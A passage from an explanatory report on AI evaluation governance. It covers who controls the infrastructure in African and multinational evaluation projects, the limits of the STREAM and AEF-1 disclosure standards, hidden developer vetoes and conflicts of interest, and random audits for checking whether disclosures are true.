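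Adan and colleagues studied who controls evaluations, which a count of disclosures can miss. They searched more than 200 sources for African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and examined the 12 that met their criteria. African teams often supplied data, language skills and test questions while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing power and the framework. Teams that designed an evaluation but didn't control its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

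They found a similar division of labour in three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and Britain, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. They were credited as co-authors, but there is no record that Kenya ran any models. This doesn't prove that Kenya was unable to run them.

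A joint report should state who designed the tasks, who ran the models and who could have repeated the work alone, because the division of labour affects how much the result is worth. Without these details, a reader who sees ten institutes listed might think that ten teams had checked the model. If only two of them ran it, using the same questions and software, the result may be little stronger than a single test.

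Adan and colleagues also identify a gap that no survey of completed reports can fill. AEF-1 is used to judge evaluations that took place, so it only covers evaluators who had enough access to carry one out. An organisation that couldn't afford the computing power, or that a developer turned away, publishes nothing to score. If every published report met AEF-1, conditions might be good everywhere, or evaluators offered bad conditions might all have declined or been refused.

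### What the counts cannot show

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A report can meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. A STREAM score is therefore not a sound basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

A report can score low on STREAM even when the missing information is public. STREAM counts only what appears in a single document, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison that the benchmark's designers published elsewhere. This rule is sensible for readers, who shouldn't have to search several papers to understand one result. But someone measuring how much a company has made public should count the other documents too.

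Counts are even less reliable for restrictions. In the Danish study of clinical trials, most of the protocols contained restrictions, but none of the published articles mentioned them. Similarly, if 80 of 100 AI evaluations don't mention a veto, anywhere from none to all of those 80 could have been done under one. If a checklist requires an explicit "no", an evaluator has to lie to conceal a veto, which makes it much better than a checklist that lets evaluators skip the question.

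Even an explicit, accurate answer can mislead. METR accurately answered "No" on simultaneous employment, but one evaluator had job talks with Anthropic. A survey would have counted METR's answer as a completed disclosure with no conflict.

Scores may also rise because companies learn what the scorers want. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two reports with a draft of the standard, then clarified unclear criteria. Two reports are too few to show how consistently different people would score other reports.

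The only way to find out whether disclosures are true is to check some of them against the contracts, logs and drafts they describe. If a government body picked 20 disclosures at random and all of them matched the records, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all disclosures were false. If it checked 60 and all matched, the limit would fall to about 5%. Evaluators and developers would have to keep the records and let the body see them, which each evaluation contract could require.
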